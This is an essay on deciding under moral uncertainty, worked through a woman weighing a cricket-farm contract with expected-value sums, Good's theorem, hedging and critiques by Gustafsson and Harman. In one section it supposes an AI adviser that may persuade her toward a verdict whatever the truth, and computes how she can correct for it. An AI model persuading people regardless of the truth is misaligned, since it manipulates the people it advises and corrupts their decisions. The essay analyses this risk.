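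## How to act before the reflection has been done

Suppose a cricket farm offers the woman in the insect-farming case a contract that she can never cancel. On a single scale for money and morality, signing is worth +10 if insect farming is not wrong and −30 if it is, and refusing is worth 0. If her credence that it is wrong is c, the expected value of signing is 10(1 − c) − 30c, or 10 − 40c, so she should sign only if c is below 0.25. Her credence is now 0.30, which gives signing an expected value of −2, so she should refuse if she has to answer today.

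She should also refuse if she trusts her forecast completely and moves to 0.54, where signing is worth −11.6. It has been hard to settle which credence she should hold, but both candidates are above 0.25, so the answer doesn't affect today's choice. Whether she should choose today at all matters more.

### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who will conditionalize on it and then choose the best act. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. "Free" is a strong condition. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that getting the information must take no time and forfeit no opportunities, as well as cost no money.

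Suppose a year of sound reflection would bring the woman's credence to 0.9 with probability 0.25 and to 0.1 with probability 0.75. She forecasts these probabilities after setting aside the chance of persuasion.

| | She ends at 0.9 (probability 0.25) | She ends at 0.1 (probability 0.75) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign today | −26 | +6 | −2 |
| Refuse today | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then choose | 0 | +6 | 4.5 |

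The table contains the whole proof. In each column, the bottom row takes the larger of the two numbers above it, so its average can't be smaller than the average of either row above. Schwarz makes the general point in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that deciding now yields the maximum of some averages, which is never greater than the average of the maxima, which waiting yields.

Waiting is therefore worth 4.5 before she subtracts what she loses by delaying. It has this value only because one of the two verdicts would change what she does. If she could end the year only at 0.28 or 0.32, she would refuse either way, and waiting would be worth nothing.

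The 4.5 is also an expected value based on her present credences, so she may still be unlucky. There is a 7.5% chance, already included in the 4.5, that she will reason well, end at a credence of 0.1, sign, and be wrong about insect farming.

Good's proof concerns experiments, but the woman will spend much of her year thinking. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the theorem still holds when a person only thinks, provided that she regards the coming change in her credences as learning. He makes this condition precise with a relative of Reflection, which requires that her present credence, on the supposition that her later credence will fall within some range, fall within that range too. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes the theorem as showing that a Bayesian agent "trusts a more informed version of itself". So the theorem applies to the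 woman only where she is willing to defer to her later self.

### How distortion breaks the guarantee

Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. Looking at something must not change it, as happens in the film where Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The information also must not spoil the options. In Schwarz's example, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography would do better not to read a summary that names the villain.

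The most important assumption for the woman is that she will conditionalize and then act on the result. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor, Khan, is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalize on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The experiment itself takes nothing from him, but he would do better to decide before he sees the result.

A persuasive adviser can have a milder effect of the same kind. Suppose there is a probability p that the AI system will talk the woman down to 0.1 whatever the truth about insect farming, and that she will then act on that credence. She will sign, although she has learned nothing and signing is still worth −2 by her present lights. Otherwise her reflection will be sound. The value of waiting is then:

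(1 − p) × 4.5 + p × (−2) = 4.5 − 6.5p

This is negative once p exceeds about 0.69. Beyond that point she would do better to refuse today and never open the conversation.

The direction of the persuasion matters a lot. She forecast a 0.40 chance of being too easily persuaded toward 0.9. If that happens, she will refuse the contract, as she would today, so waiting is worth 0.60 × 4.5, or 2.7. This persuasion may make her miss a good contract, but only persuasion toward an act she would now reject can leave her worse off than refusing now. Since she is inclined to refuse, she should be most wary of an adviser who wants her to sign, such as one the cricket farm supplies.

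A change in her values can do the same damage. Good's theorem assumes she will judge the outcomes later as she judges them now. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends this kind of reasoning to people who refine their values, and she may welcome some refinements. But if she expects to stop caring about crickets merely because she is tired of the subject, she should include that in p.

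Looking first can be a mistake even when nobody interferes. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions, which a person can read at a glance only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, but it is odd. If the number is even, she becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. Suppose she can bet on either even or odd, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, she would decline both bets, but after looking she would always buy the losing one. Like the detective in the burglary case, she can't correct for this because she can't tell exactly what she has learned.

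Ahmed and Salow conclude that people should make what they do depend on the answer to a question, rather than simply investigate before acting. The woman wants her decision to sign to depend on whether insect farming is wrong, but if the adviser will talk her down whether or not it is, her decision depends on the adviser instead.

### Correcting before signing

She can restore the guarantee by correcting the later credence for expected distortion before she acts on it. If she ends at 0.1, she got there either through sound reasoning, in which case 0.1 is right, or through persuasion, in which case she should still be at 0.30. The credence she should act on is:

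0.1 + 0.2 × p / (p + 0.75(1 − p))

The fraction is the probability that persuasion was responsible, given that she ended at 0.1.

| p | Credence she should act on if she ends at 0.1 | Value of waiting, uncorrected | Value of waiting, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −2 | 0 |

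The correction changes her choice only when it raises her credence above 0.25, which happens exactly when p exceeds 0.69. She then refuses, so apart from what she loses by waiting, she never does worse than if she had refused at the start.

Being free to ignore what she has heard protects her. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) contains a similar result for people whose credences are ranges and who judge each plan by its lowest expected value across the range. Free information can make such people worse off if they have to act on it, but not if they may stick to what they would have done anyway.

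Her estimate of p may be wrong. If she puts it at 0.4 when everything she knows supports 0.8, she will sign at 0.1 and should expect to lose by it. Since her estimate is little more than a guess, she would be sensible to refuse unless the corrected credence is well below 0.25.

She may also fail to make the correction when the time comes. *The Value of Biased Information* (Das 2023) describes a man who is 99% sure that a wall is red and knows that red lighting will make it look red if it is white. Some philosophers think that evidence can be false. If they are right, and his evidence will be that the wall is red whatever its colour, conditionalizing will make him certain that it is red. He can foresee this before he enters the room, but once inside he will no longer have the doubt he needs to correct for it. Das argues that in such a case it can be irrational to gather evidence and use it,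 even at no cost. After a year with a persuasive adviser, the woman may be just as sure that nobody has misled her.

So she should work out the correction today and write it down as a rule for when to sign. If p is above 0.69, the rule is to refuse to sign no matter what she later thinks, and she might ask a friend to hold her to it.

Some evidence suggests that people can correct for a bias they know about. In a simple experiment in *The Value of and Demand for Diverse News Sources*, Calford and Chakraborty gave people openly biased signals, and 63% still made unbiased reports. The few who made biased reports were divided between correcting too little and correcting too much. But these people could see the bias, while the woman has to infer hers from checks on the adviser, and a year of moral argument gives her many more ways to get the correction wrong.

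### When to move, wait or hedge

If a person can foresee which way she will revise her opinion, and trusts the revision, she should make it now. Suppose a woman has credence 0.20 that insect farming is wrong, which makes signing look worth +2 to her. She expects her credence to average 0.40 after reflection, and she can't find any distortion in that forecast. At 0.40, signing is worth −6. If she signs today because she hasn't yet heard the arguments, she is acting on a credence that she already has reason to think is too low.

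A person can often foresee that her credence will change a lot, but not in which direction. Sound reflection would take the first woman's credence from 0.30 to either 0.9 or 0.1. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 0.30, so the forecast gives her no reason to change her credence now. It does give her a reason to wait, worth 4.5. Her credence today should match the weighted average of her possible later credences, while the value of waiting depends on how far apart they are and whether the credence at which she would change her decision lies between them.

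The farm may withdraw the offer while she waits, though. If it would hold the offer open for a fee, she should pay up to 4.5, assuming that the reflection will be sound. A permanent refusal is as irreversible as signing, so she shouldn't prefer it merely because it feels like doing nothing.

If the farm won't wait, she can hedge. Suppose it will let her take a tenth of the contract for a year, with the right to take the rest afterwards. The trial is worth +1 if insect farming is not wrong and −3 if it is, so its expected value is −0.2. The right to the other nine tenths is worth 0.9 × 4.5, or 4.05. Together they are worth 3.85, much better than losing the offer.

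She knows that the trial can't be the best choice, because she should have refused if insect farming is wrong and signed for everything if it isn't. That is no objection to the trial. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe a well-known case in which 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts, a flood is coming, and a rescuer has no idea which shaft they are in. All the miners live if the rescuer blocks the right shaft, all die if the rescuer blocks the wrong one, and ten die if the rescuer blocks neither. The rescuer should block neither, even though one of the other choices is certain to be better.

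The trial has two weaknesses that the miners' case lacks. First, part of her income will come from crickets for a year, which makes her more likely to talk herself down to 0.1. If she doesn't correct for this, the hedge is worth 3.85 − 5.85p, which is negative once p exceeds about 0.66. Second, a smaller contract doesn't always make the wrong proportionally smaller. If the wrong lies in taking part at all, a small contract may be nearly as bad as a large one.

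### Comparing stakes across moral views

All these sums put +10 and −30 on one scale, but the two numbers may come from different moral views. If the wrong were worth −20 instead, signing would be worth +1 at her present credence, and she should sign today. Gustafsson (2022) says in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that such exchange rates seem arbitrary because moral theories typically don't specify how their valuations compare with those of other theories. The problem would not arise if she doubted only whether crickets feel pain, since both numbers would then come from a single moral view.

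She could avoid comparisons by acting on the view she finds most credible, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. Her credence that insect farming is not wrong is 0.70, so she would sign, no matter how terrible the wrong would be if that view were mistaken.

Gustafsson shows that this rule leads to bad choices when people expect their moral credences to change. Suppose someone gives credence 0.5 to each of two theories and knows that a new argument will raise one of them to 0.6, but not which. She will then choose between a bold act, which the theory that gained rates at 5 and the other rates at 1, and a safe act, which both rate at 4. Under My Favourite Theory, she chooses the bold act each time. If the first theory is true, the argument will favour it with probability 0.6, so her plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 by that theory. The same calculation gives 3.4 for the second theory. Always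 choosing the safe act is worth 4 by both theories, so she follows a plan that both rate as worse.

The calculation never compares one theory's units with the other's. Gustafsson finds the same fault in several other rules that avoid such comparisons, including the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be right. The woman therefore has good reason to accept a rough comparison and test how much her decision depends on it. At a probability of 0.30, she should refuse today if the wrong would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as the contract would be good. She may be able to judge that without defending the exact figure of −30.

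### Whether moral uncertainty should count at all

A more radical objection is that her moral credences shouldn't enter the sum. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that what a person should do usually depends on her beliefs about non-moral facts and on which moral view is actually true. A police officer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets should not practise shooting, because she might kill someone. Harman contrasts her with Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive. Bob has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching women to drive is a grave wrong, and he has a 10% credence that the speaker is right. If the supposed wrong were grave enough, a sum like the woman's would favour breaking his promise. Harman thinks Bob should plainly keep it, since he knows all the relevant non-moral facts and the speaker is mistaken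 about morality.

Harman's main argument concerns blame. If people should act as their moral credences recommend, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should act on it, and she thinks it would follow that he is blameless. But a Mafia member who kills innocent people because he sincerely believes that loyalty requires it is not blameless. Knowing that he is killing innocent people is enough to make him blameworthy.

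In the earlier version of the woman's case, she had credence 0.5 that crickets feel pain and 0.6 that their pain would outweigh the benefits of farming. Harman's view lets her use the first credence but not the second. If insect pain would in fact outweigh the benefits, signing carries a 50% risk of wrongdoing and is worth −10, so she should refuse. If it would not, she should sign. A forecast could still give her evidence about crickets. Harman allows that when an adviser with sound moral views says that pressing a button may be gravely wrong, the listener learns that pressing it may hurt someone.

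The usual reply, which Kaczmarek and Lloyd trace to William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord among others, is that people should handle moral uncertainty the same way they should handle uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected value. This analogy alone won't persuade Harman, who denies that the two kinds of uncertainty are alike. But the woman can't use Harman's view to decide what to do, because she doesn't know whether insect pain would outweigh the benefits.

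Andrew Sepielli's work suggests a way to separate the questions, by distinguishing what someone should do relative to her non-moral beliefs from what she should do relative to all her beliefs, including her moral ones. Harman replies that her view is about the second question too. Someone who mistakes a bad way of reasoning for a good one should not believe its conclusions, even taking her mistake into account, and Harman thinks the same can hold for moral mistakes. She grants that if Bob were guided by his moral credences, he should break his promise. But she finds this no more interesting than what Nora should think about the age of the earth if she ignored the scientists and considered only what Tom says. The comparison seems unfair to the woman, because Nora leaves out better evidence, whereas the woman's credences are supposed to reflect everything she knows.

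A defender of the sums can also deny that following your credences makes you blameless. Perhaps the Mafia member follows his credences and is still to blame, because he doesn't care enough about the people he kills. The woman could then use her credences to choose without expecting that to excuse her if she chooses wrongly.

Even so, maximising expected value may be too demanding. Kaczmarek and Lloyd consider someone who could stop a runaway trolley and save five strangers by sacrificing her legs. She is confident that morality permits her to do either, but has some credence in a stricter view that requires the sacrifice. If the permissive view rates the two acts as equally choiceworthy, maximising expected value requires the sacrifice, however small her credence in the stricter view. They propose a modified rule that leaves people more freedom. Under such a rule, the woman deciding about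 the contract might be free to turn it down today, even though waiting has the higher expected value.
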